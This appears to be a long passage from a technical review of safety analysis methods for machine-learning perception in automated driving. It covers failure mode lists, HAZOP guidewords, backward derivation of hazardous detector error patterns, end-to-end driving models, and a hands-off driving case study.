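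The result depends heavily on the cruise control, which can be ordinary software. If it never brakes at more than 2 m/s² for a sign, the car loses only about 14 km/h in the first two seconds, and the driver has time to press the accelerator. This cap adds little risk, because a car that passes a speed limit sign slightly too fast rarely hits anything, but the same cap could be fatal if the car had to brake for a pedestrian.

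An error in the distance has a milder effect. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h, a 60 km/h limit starts in 150 metres, and the model estimates 200 metres. If the cruise control brakes evenly over the estimated distance, the car passes the sign at about 72 km/h. This is illegal, and near a school it could be dangerous.

In most cars, traffic sign recognition only shows the speed limit to the driver. The model has far less influence in such a car, but the list of failure modes would be the same. In the US military scheme, the dashboard display was an example of category 4, and a model that sets the car's speed would be in category 2 or 1. The extended list includes no rating of influence or severity, so the team has to add both when it fills in the effects.

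Campean and colleagues describe their validation as preliminary. It shows that the eight types can describe wrong outputs of both kinds, including an overestimated distance to a correctly read sign. It doesn't show that the extension helps teams find more failures or agree more often, because the researchers applied it themselves, on paper, to one feature. They also analysed the two outputs separately, assuming that one can be wrong while the other is right. They say that a team should take any correlation into account, and there could well be some, because if the model picks up a sign on a parallel road, both the limit and the distance will be wrong.

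### Confusions between classes

A sign reader that distinguishes 12 speed limits can mistake one for another in 132 ways, and the single failure mode "partial function" covers all of them. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank such confusions by risk in different driving scenarios, and gives reading 60 as 120 as an example of a dangerous one.

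In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed classification FMEA (C-FMEA), a general method for classifiers. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model reports each class for each true class. The small example below uses invented counts. The plus signs are severity ratings from *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), where four plus signs is the worst rating.

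| True object | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports background |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pedestrians | 990, correct | 10, severity ++++ |
| 1,000 patches of background | 10, severity + | 990, correct |

A pedestrian detector that misses a person may cause the car to drive into them, while one that detects a person who isn't there may make the car brake for nothing. These errors differ in severity even if each happens once in a hundred cases. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction in aviation terms, calling a missed pedestrian catastrophic and a false one "solely major". It adds that the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, usually treats the two errors alike.

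Accuracy also ignores how severe each error is. The model in the table is right 99 percent of the time. A second model that missed 5 pedestrians and raised 40 false alarms would be right less than 98 percent of the time, but it would probably be safer for a slow shuttle. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* suggests building the severity ratings into training, so that classifying a pedestrian as background carries a higher penalty.

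Errors with equal rates in a test set can occur in different numbers on the road. A car's camera captures far more background than pedestrians, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce many more errors than a 1% miss rate. On a motorway, where a sudden stop is dangerous and pedestrians are rare, the false alarms could be the bigger problem. A fixed severity for each pair of classes can't account for how often each error occurs or where the car is driving.

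C-FMEA goes further by assessing each confusion against the driving policy, the rules that determine how the car acts on what it perceives. Czarnecki explains in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* that the analysis covers two effects, the added risk and the "progress cost", such as the delay from an unnecessary stop. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has no effect if the car treats both the same way, such as by keeping the same distance. But if the car predicts that cyclists will continue along the road, it may not anticipate the pedestrian stepping in front of it. C-FMEA has no separate influence score, but its assessment of effects already accounts for how the software responds to the model's output.

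C-FMEA also handles uncertain classifications. A classifier may give 55 percent to pedestrian and 40 percent to cyclist, and a worksheet can't have a row for every possible split, so C-FMEA replaces the percentages with a broader class that covers the plausible answers. In Czarnecki's example, "foreground" covers pedestrian and cyclist, "other" covers everything else, and "any" covers both "foreground" and "other". Reporting a pedestrian as "foreground" is vague but correct, and the car can still respond safely if its policy treats all foreground objects with care. Reporting a pedestrian as "any" leaves open whether anyone is there, so the car has to either slow down for what may be an empty road or accept some risk.

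The broader classes allow a team to set stricter targets for the distinctions that matter most. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* gives an error level of 10⁻⁹ for whether something blocks the lane and 10⁻⁴ for whether the obstacle is a static object or a vehicle. A car that confuses a parked van with a slow one can still avoid it if it stops for both. Czarnecki concluded at the time that nobody could assure learned models to the level needed for collision avoidance, and that they were more useful for anticipating risks further ahead. The research car his group built has a second path that detects static obstacles using lidar and no machine learning, which reduces the learned model's influence on the most critical decision.

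### Guidewords for perception systems

A confusion matrix suits a model that assigns one label to one object. A car must also estimate the lane's position, the road's curvature and the speed of the vehicle ahead. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) list errors in all of these using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Engineers at a chemical plant apply a set of guidewords to the flow in each pipe. "More" applied to pressure, for example, prompts them to ask what happens if the pressure is too high.

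Software engineers had already simplified HAZOP in the 1990s, but they assumed that the data consisted of simple values. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the original eleven guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in what the car's internal picture of the road contains, not the order in which the objects arrived. They added "intermittent" because real systems had recognised an object, lost it and recognised it again.

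| Guideword | Error in the car's picture of the road |
|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object |
| More | Reports several objects too many |
| Less | Misses several objects |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there |
| Part of | Misses part of what is there |
| Other than, or instead | Gives an object the wrong class |
| Reverse | Gets a direction wrong, such as a pedestrian walking away instead of closer |
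| Early | Reports an object sooner than necessary and may trigger a needless response |
| Late | Reports an object too late for a safe response |
| Intermittent | Reports an object in some images only, or keeps changing its class |

Molloy and McDermid illustrate several of these guidewords with real malfunctions. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another took the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). They consider the first error unlikely to be dangerous because the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. The second could be worse because the car might slow down when the drivers behind didn't expect it. They admit that five of the guidewords overlap and may, with experience, be reduced to false positives and false negatives.

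Molloy and McDermid's worked example is a feature that keeps a car in its lane. They divide it into services such as camera-based lane centring and radar-based cruise control. For each piece of information a service needs, they apply the guidewords and record the error, hazard, road type, consequences and possible causes. Three entries from the lane-centring tables show how much the road type matters.

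| Error | Motorway | A road | Urban road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes another area for part of the road | Car may drive on the hard shoulder or verge | Car may drive on the verge or in a bus or cycle lane | Car may drive in a bus or cycle lane or on the pavement |
| Sees too few lane markings | Car may cross into other lanes | Car may cross into oncoming traffic | Same as on an A road |
| Expects a sharper bend than there is | Another car cuts into the gap | Traffic builds up and drivers overtake in frustration | Traffic builds up |

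The tables do not score severity or probability. They list the same outcome, "material damage injury or death", for driving on a pavement and driving on a hard shoulder, so a team would still have to decide which deserves more work. They also do not record the driver's influence. Molloy and McDermid deliberately ignore the level of automation when they look for malfunctions, so a supervised car gets the same rows as a driverless one.

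The tables also cover only 26 of the 60 possible combinations of lane centring's six pieces of information with the ten guidewords. None of the 26 uses "early" or "late", although the extended AIAG-VDA list has a separate failure mode for each. Molloy and McDermid say that timing errors are difficult to illustrate with still images, but a lane position that arrives half a second late could easily cause a car to leave its lane in a bend.

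Even a good prompt can lead to a wrong entry. The table for radar emergency braking lists braking too early as the effect of overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, and braking too late as the effect of underestimating it. These effects are reversed, though the cruise control table has them right. Somebody who didn't fill in the worksheet should probably check its effects column, since a reversed effect can make a dangerous error look like a nuisance.

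Molloy and McDermid point out that such malfunctions keep turning up in cars on the road, in reply to the possible objection that competent engineers would find all these problems anyway. Some of the requirements that follow from their tables are very simple. For example, a forward-facing radar can't detect a vehicle at a negative distance, so the software should reject that value. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

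They were also trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building. That trial could show whether the guidewords are usable, but not whether they find the failure modes that matter in traffic. The method assumes a team has already identified the hazards of the whole vehicle. McDermid co-wrote guidance for that earlier step, and its current version is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026).

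### Why a list of failure modes stays incomplete

None of these methods can prove that a list of failure modes is complete. The basic reason, which the University of Waterloo's *AssuredAI* project also gives, is that the model has no complete specification. Without a full description of what the model should do, engineers cannot derive every way it might fail.

This objection is right about causes but only partly right about outputs. A classifier with four classes can make 12 kinds of error on a single object, and a team can list them all. The team can't list every scene that leads to each error, such as every combination of clothing, posture and light in which the model misses a pedestrian. Ordinary parts have a similar problem, but engineers can plan for a valve sticking open or closed without knowing every kind of dirt that might cause it.

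A complete table of classes can still leave out something important. In Czarnecki's hierarchy, a cow belongs to "other", along with the road. If the model reports a cow as "other", this counts as correct in the confusion matrix, even if the cow is standing in the lane. A team can add a class for animals, but it will then have the same problem with fallen cargo. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) offers a more orderly way to choose the classes, based on traffic law, safety and what perception needs. It derives them by argument and acknowledges that their usefulness for driving still has to be tested.

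A list of wrong outputs also misses hazards that come from correct ones. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a lane-keeping model that accurately locates old road markings that no longer apply after roadworks, measures the distance to them correctly and leads the car into the next lane. One could call this an error if the specification had said "find the lane now in force" instead of "find the lane markings". On that reading, the problem is in the worksheet's function column, and a team that looks only for deviations from that column wouldn't notice it.

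Smith and colleagues sort outputs by whether the developers expected them and whether they are accurate, then ask whether the result could be hazardous in each of the four cases. They intend this as an addition to FMEA. For unexpected outputs, they think prevention during development will achieve less and the car will have to rely more on detecting and handling problems while it drives.

The best practical reply to the objection is to keep the list open. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) combines an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector with analysis that works back from failures found in testing to their causes. Its example requirement is that the model detects each pedestrian in the critical range within any sequence of N images, so a miss in one image is not necessarily a failure, but a long run of misses is. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) extends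 this to the requirements. Developers use each failure they discover to look for hidden assumptions, then revise the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement. One of the paper's demonstrations is an autonomous driving system.

Other recent work looks for problems that no one listed in advance. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool that compares the data a model receives on the road with its training data and estimates how reliable the model's output is. The estimate goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, so the calculated risk changes as the car drives. The paper's example is a simulated platoon of vehicles that recognises traffic signs. If the images start to differ from the training data, the platoon can adapt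 even if no one had listed the cause, such as a particular kind of fog, as a failure mode.

This helps only if the tool detects that something is unfamiliar. Czarnecki judged such detection far from useful in practice when he prepared his slides, and a simulation can't be used to determine whether it now works well enough on real roads. It also doesn't help when a model misses a pedestrian in a scene very similar to those it trained on. For such failures, a team still needs rows, tests and a second sensor.

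*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) combines the two approaches in one worksheet, which gives the typical causes, observable signals and controls for each failure mode. It covers AI in general, and the causes include unclear responsibilities and people who trust the system too much. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) presents a separate method for failures in the training process.

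### The same error in different traffic

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead and the camera model misses them for one second. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 14 metres in that second. Even if it then brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops with about 7 metres to spare. The model makes the same one-second error in both cases, so no single severity score is right for both.

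*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of a car approaching a crossing. With an identical confusion matrix, a slower car recovered more easily from misclassifications because it had more chances to correct them before reaching the crossing. Tuning the model to miss fewer pedestrians also made the car more likely to stop when nobody was there.

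Many errors have no effect. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the planner's decision by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A false alarm in the neighbouring lane may do neither. Czarnecki uses a similar test. Each state of the world has a set of safe actions, and an error is irrelevant if the true and perceived states have the same set. An error becomes dangerous when an action that is safe in the perceived state, such as driving on, is unsafe in the true state.

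These definitions come close to measuring influence because they are based on whether the car's behaviour depends on the error, but they apply to only one moment in one scene. Over a whole journey, a model's influence would depend on how often such moments occur and whether the other sensors or the driver would correct the error in time.

A team can still score severity in two simple ways. It can use the worst credible scene for every row, but then almost any error in pedestrian detection gets the top score, and severity no longer helps to rank the rows. Or it can give each type of scene its own row, as Molloy and McDermid do with their three types of road. They warn of a "combinatorial explosion", and their tables don't yet distinguish speeds or operating modes such as moving off from a standstill.

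A compromise is possible because the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 already rates severity, exposure and controllability for particular driving situations. The team could link each wrong output to the hazards it can cause and use the severity ratings from that analysis. It would then need a new row only when a change of scene leads to a different hazard or severity class. The missed pedestrian would need separate rows for 30 and 50 km/h, but probably not for 50 and 55 km/h.

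The scene matters for runtime monitors too, because a monitor that reacted to every wrong output would often interrupt the car for harmless errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore tested whether monitors stopped hazardous misperceptions and ignored harmless ones. One type of statistical classifier improved safety the most. A monitor built from fuzzy rules left about as much remaining hazard as the other classifiers, but interfered much less with the perception system's normal work. Engineers could also read its rules and use them to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the feature should work.

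## Tracing hazardous vehicle behaviour back to perception errors

A monitor can ignore harmless errors only if its designers know which errors are harmful. They can find the harmful ones by starting with a hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as a failure to brake, and working backwards through the software to the model errors that could cause it. The failure lists in the previous section go in the opposite direction, from a wrong output to its effects.

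In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) present such a method, developed at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO. STEAM is a model of how errors lead to hazardous behaviour, and MoSAFE is the procedure for applying it to a particular car. Both build on ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. The standard suggests analysing the system's architecture for weaknesses but, according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, offers no concrete way to do so. Their example is a feature that controls the car's speed, either to assist a driver or as part of a driverless system.

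### Errors over time

A detector based on a camera or lidar (a laser scanner) may produce ten results a second. If it misses a stopped car in one frame (a single image or scan), the vehicle loses a tenth of a second of braking and can compensate by braking slightly harder. If it misses the car for three seconds, even full braking may not prevent a collision. An FMEA worksheet would list both misses under the same failure mode.

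Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore analyse sequences of errors. A hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how far and for how long the vehicle must deviate from its intended behaviour before harm can follow in a given situation, for example "no braking for at least two seconds in total while approaching a stopped car". A hazardous error pattern specifies the same for one component's output, for example "the detector misses the stopped car in at least 19 frames".

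A perception error is a difference between what the system perceives and what is on the road. Prediction and planning have no single correct answer to compare against. A prediction error could be leaving out a likely outcome, such as another car turning, and a planning error is a departure from the desired driving policy.

The method also sorts the conditions of a scene by whether they affect the sensor data, the harm, or both. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Its colour affects only the sensor data, and the grip of the road affects only the harm, at least for a camera. Engineers can therefore ignore colour when they assess how dangerous a braking failure is, but include it when they test the detector.

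### From a braking failure to missed frames

The backward steps use weakest preconditions, an idea from the mathematics of checking computer programs. The weakest precondition of a result is the broadest condition on the inputs that guarantees it. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two doors is open. The weakest precondition for the alarm is that at least one door is open. Requiring both doors to be open would also guarantee the alarm, but would miss the cases where only one is open. In a safety analysis, too narrow a condition would leave out dangerous errors.

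In the worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped car. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind it. In an emergency it can brake at 8 m/s². The planner repeatedly calculates

required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × (distance to the stopped car − 5 m))

and applies the result once it reaches 1 m/s². Below that, the car keeps its speed or accelerates back to 15 m/s.

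The vehicle's hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption. For each severity class, they calculate the shortest interruption that could lead to a crash of that severity.

| Severity | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption | Steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s | 19 |
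| S1 | 5.3–7.8 m/s | 2.29 s | 23 |
| S2 | 7.8–10.3 m/s | 2.76 s | 28 |
| S3 | Above 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s | 36 |

The shortest dangerous interruption comes late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the stopped car. One long interruption is worse than several short ones. In the example, a single well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds leads to an impact at 6 m/s, the same speed as with two interruptions totalling 4 seconds.

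The S3 limit looks slightly too high. If the moving car stops braking at 6.9 m/s, 29 metres from the stationary car, and accelerates at 1 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 10.3 m/s after about 3.4 seconds. That would put the limit at 34 steps. The severity classes also apply only to belted people in the front seats of the moving car. A pedestrian could suffer severe injuries at speeds that leave these occupants unhurt, so the feature needs a different table for pedestrians.

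The next task is to find the inputs that would make the planner stop braking. If the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, reports nothing ahead, the planner receives the sensor's maximum range as the distance. The required braking then falls below 1 m/s², and the car stops braking. Each time step without a tracked object therefore produces exactly one step without braking. The vehicle's hazardous pattern is no braking in at least 19 of the 150 steps that a normal approach takes, so the tracker's hazardous pattern is no object reported in at least 19 of those steps.

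A tracker keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. The exact set of detector errors that defeats this logic is hard to write down, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a simpler, broader set. The tracker can bridge missed detections but never adds new ones, so 19 steps without a tracked object require at least 19 frames in which the detector misses the stopped car. If the misses come at the very start, before the tracker has registered the car, it bridges none of them.

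The derivation ends at the detector because it is a neural network, and nobody can work out from its learned parameters which images would cause 19 misses. Engineers instead have to measure how often the pattern occurs.

If the detector misses the stopped car in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, missed detections can't cause a crash in this scenario, provided that the approaching car otherwise has exact speed and distance data and reacts without delay. Reaching 19 misses doesn't necessarily cause a crash. For example, a detector that misses the stopped car in every third frame produces 50 misses, enough for the S3 pattern, but a tracker that bridges several misses in a row would remove them all.

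ISO 21448 also asks developers to identify triggering conditions, such as glare, that lead to hazardous errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this useful for improving a detector but unnecessary for assuring its safety. They would group the expected conditions by factors such as weather and vehicle type, and measure how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in each group. This avoids having to prove why a detector missed a particular car, when the reason may involve something in the background that nobody can describe. But a group's average can hide a high error rate in an unusual condition, as the day and night rates in the first section showed.

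### The simulator check

To test their equations, Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran a complete driving program with a lidar detector in a detailed vehicle simulator. They set the parameters to match the program, included its reaction time, and then deleted detections of the stopped car before they reached the tracker.

The equations predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe once the tracker had registered the car, since the tracker could make up for 9 and the brakes for 7. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no crashes in 100 runs, 24 caused crashes in 17 percent of runs, and 27 caused a crash every time. The equations were conservative mainly because the simulated car didn't accelerate as hard as they assumed.

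Czarnecki and Kuwajima take 24 misses in the 56 frames of a normal stop as the hazardous pattern for this car. That gives up much of the safety margin. Zero crashes in 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 percent. In every run, the misses occurred at the moment calculated to be the worst, so the simulations could not have shown whether another moment was worse. A cautious team would keep 16 as the safe number of misses until it had tried other moments and speeds.

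The equations saved a lot of computing. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more.

### Linking detector tests to crashes

Limiting missed frames is only useful if it also limits crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), a larger team from Waterloo and DENSO, had already worked on this connection in *The missing link*. They found a gap in published safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. One template included example claims that the car crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images. It did not explain how the detector's accuracy affected the crash rate.

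Their linking argument fills this gap in five steps:

1. The top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by the perception component's errors stays below a set limit.
2. The team divides this limit among driving situations, each paired with the error pattern that is dangerous in it. It reserves a share for situations that nobody listed.
3. For each situation, the team multiplies three probabilities: that the situation arises, that the error pattern occurs in it, and that the two together end in a crash. It must also show that the pattern includes every dangerous sequence of errors.
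4. The team splits the probability of the error pattern by viewing conditions, such as rain or a crowded street.
5. A formula connects the pattern to the error rate for single frames, which an ordinary test can measure.

Failure lists are still useful in step 3, where Salay and colleagues suggest FMEA, including the version for classifiers, as evidence that the team has overlooked no dangerous pattern. For the reserve in step 2, they cite a US catalogue of situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 percent could be a starting point, but only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

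The case study is again an approach to a stopped car, this time at up to 40 km/h. The research car can brake at only 2.86 m/s², so an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough for a crash. The tracker can bridge nine missed frames, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55.

Salay and colleagues tested the lidar detector PointPillars on recordings made in Karlsruhe on clear summer days. They counted only failures to detect the car directly ahead, and treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as crowded.

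| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit for 14 or more misses in one approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The total, weighted by how common each type of scene is, is at most about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of it because they have only 67 test frames, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. The easiest way to lower the calculated risk would be to test more crowded scenes before retraining the detector.

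More seriously, the calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the one before. A detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably go on missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. The dangerous sequence then occurs at least once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose a separate formula for unusual cars.

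### Using the derivation to rank errors

Both methods rate the severity of a vehicle behaviour and limit how often the errors behind it may occur, but neither scores influence. However, the derivation measures influence in one situation, by the number of errors the rest of the car can tolerate. The detector in the simulated car can miss a tracked obstacle for 16 frames before a crash becomes possible under the equations. A detector whose first miss could cause a crash would have much more influence.

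This removes many errors from the ranking. If the only hazard is hitting a stopped car ahead, a missed car in a parking bay doesn't count, and neither does a short run of misses. Some large errors drop out too. In the example at 54 km/h, halving the required braking throughout the approach makes the car overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, so it doesn't reach the stopped car 5 metres beyond that point. Because the formula squares the speed, a speed reading that is 29 percent too low has the same effect as halving the braking. On a list of sensor errors, this speed error would probably look worse than a two-second gap in detection, even though the gap can cause a crash.

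A team can rank the remaining errors by the worst crash they could lead to, then set stricter limits for sequences of 36 misses than for sequences of 19. Salay and colleagues similarly make a parallel argument for each severity level.

The ranking can also be used to identify changes outside the model that would reduce the model's influence. If the car in the case study could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 2.86, the same equations would allow an interruption of about 0.9 seconds. The car could then tolerate about twice as many missed frames without any change to the detector. But on the military scale from the second section, better brakes wouldn't change the model's control category.

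An error that is irrelevant to one hazard may still matter for another. For example, a false obstacle can cause unintended hard braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list that hazard but don't derive error patterns for it. They applied the method to six scenarios, which cover interrupted or weak braking, unintended acceleration and failure to yield, and left steering errors for future work. The safety case also leaves out the driver, so a team working on an assistance feature would have to account for how quickly drivers notice that the vehicle isn't braking.

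The results are also limited to one version of the software. A new tracker that drops objects after three missed frames instead of nine would make some formerly harmless sequences dangerous, even if the detector stayed the same.

### Driving models without known interfaces

Tracing hazardous behaviour back to a perception error depends on knowing what passes between the modules. For example, if the planner receives a distance, engineers can work out what it does when that distance is wrong. An end-to-end driving model is instead trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic end-to-end models, which are a single network, from modular ones, which have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning that are trained together.

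Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that only half of their method carries over to systems that consist mainly of neural networks. Engineers can still calculate how long a braking interruption must last to cause a crash, because this doesn't depend on the software, but they can't trace the interruption back through the system. Even in modular designs, the modules often exchange long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for people. Software can decode only some of this information, so a dangerous error could pass between modules in the part that nobody can read. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the source of an error in such models as still often difficult to identify.

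One option is to analyse the model from the outside, which requires no internal interfaces. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using camera images and follows instructions in ordinary language. The paper combines malfunctions of five functions with nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing, and rates how severe, likely and controllable each result would be. Unlike a pedestrian detector, SimLingo can also fail by obeying a dangerous instruction, such as to reverse when someone is behind the car. The safety case has to show that the model both rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would be useless.

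The drawback is that one of the five functions is simply to process the camera's information properly. An analysis at this level of detail can't distinguish one missed frame from thirty, so it can't remove harmless errors from the ranking.

Kou and colleagues start from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Engineers draw a diagram of what controls what, then ask whether each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. *RL-STPA* (2026), which isn't specific to driving, points out that these steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for trained control policies.

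Kou and colleagues apply them to the modules within an end-to-end model and to every stage of its development. They study a highway feature that drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. In one example, the model predicts another car's lane change inaccurately, and the vehicle doesn't keep a safe distance. Possible causes include too few complex lane changes in the training data, delays between modules, and a training objective that gives too little weight to this kind of prediction. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as adding data or changing the objective. They also add monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path, which trigger responses ranging from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off.

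This analysis can find hazards that begin long before the car is on the road, but it relies on each module doing what its name suggests. When developers train the modules together, the planner may learn to use information that the perception module was never meant to provide. The analysis also doesn't rate severity or influence, or calculate how long an error must last to be dangerous. Kou and colleagues rate their method above FMEA and standard STPA in a comparison table, but they didn't have separate teams try the methods on the same system.

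Researchers can also try to recover an interface after training. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a driving model's internal activity. The probes decoded the model's prediction of a nearby vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead, and the model's own planned path. In near-collisions, correct predictions of the critical vehicle often appeared too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the decoded plan often changed to a safer path.

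This is evidence that prediction errors can cause planning errors, and a backward derivation needs such a causal link. However, the models received a map and the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the experiment provides no evidence about perception errors. The improvement was also measured in the plan decoded from the network, and a safer decoded plan might not always lead to safer driving. The models even drove worse when Jeon and colleagues randomly removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. An engineer who assumed that the planner used its inputs sensibly would have missed this dependence on other vehicles.

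A monitor may not need access to a planner's internal activity to predict its failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when the end-to-end planner VAD would produce a path more than 2 metres, on average, from the recorded one. They scored each monitor by how often it gave a failed case a higher risk than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used the planner's internal activity scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal activity to the second monitor brought no clear improvement.

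A path 2 metres from the recorded one can be safe, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with measures such as closeness to other road users and contact with the road's edge. Again, using the internal activity gave no clear benefit. This is good news for suppliers who can't inspect the internals of a model they bought. But a monitor that predicts failure doesn't identify the error that caused it, so it doesn't help a team decide what to fix.

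The remaining options change the design. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes end-to-end systems that keep readable interfaces between their modules. This would restore some of the points where engineers could specify a hazardous error pattern, but the derivation would hold only if no important information bypassed the interfaces.

A car can also have separate software that limits what the end-to-end model may do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public evidence for such models is still better benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. It expects that practical systems will need to monitor or constrain the learned planner while they drive. NVIDIA already offers driving software that pairs an end-to-end model with a safety-certified system for perception and planning. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes combining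 the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

With such a design, engineers can apply the backward derivation to the checking software, provided its modules have known interfaces. For the stopped car, they would calculate how many frames the checker's detector could miss before the checker approved a path that led to a crash. The check reduces the end-to-end model's influence only where it can overrule the model in time and doesn't share the model's weaknesses, a condition that applies to any redundant channel.

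## Hands-off driving offered on the wrong road

A model can create a hazard without steering or braking if its output wrongly indicates that a driving feature is safe to use. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed such a case for hands-off driving in February 2026. This feature steers the car while the driver lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Its operational design domain might be divided motorways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds.

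A perception model combines data from several sensors to judge whether the car is inside that domain, and the car offers the feature only when the model's confidence is high. In the example, the car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The model wrongly identifies the road as the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or an object.

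A vehicle can offer hands-off driving on the wrong road even when nothing is broken. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists several triggering conditions that could cause this. The position update may lag, the tolerance on the position may be too wide, or the map may be out of date or give the wrong road type.

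The driver's decision to accept the offer may not be an independent check on the model. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the exact conditions the feature needs, and many would probably take the offer itself as evidence that the road is suitable. The model then has a lot of influence over whether anybody is holding the wheel. Neither of the paper's two assessments rates that influence directly.

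### Two assessments of the same error

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Unintended activation near a motorway leads to a lateral collision | Car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or object |
| Severity | S2, severe injuries, survival probable | S2 |
| Exposure | E2, low probability | Not used |
| Controllability | C2, normally controllable | C2 |
| Result | QM, no safe state required | Residual risk assessment required |

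In a residual risk assessment, the team estimates the remaining risk and compares it with an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues use the contrast to argue that a component rated QM can still affect safety, contrary to a common belief. They are right, because the QM rating only covers malfunctions, and the model in the example makes its mistake while working normally.

However, the test in ISO 21448 is very easy to meet, since severity and controllability only have to be above zero. Becker and colleagues applied the same test, from an earlier version of the standard, to 20 hazardous events of a motorway system. All 20 met it, so it didn't help to rank them. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) call this test a step back from the ASIL and criticise the standard for not explaining why it leaves out exposure.

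The example therefore shows that a QM component can need a safety assessment, but it doesn't show that the component's risk is too high. To derive countermeasures, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the first estimate of the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. They didn't build the model or estimate how often it would select the wrong road.

### One class away from an ASIL

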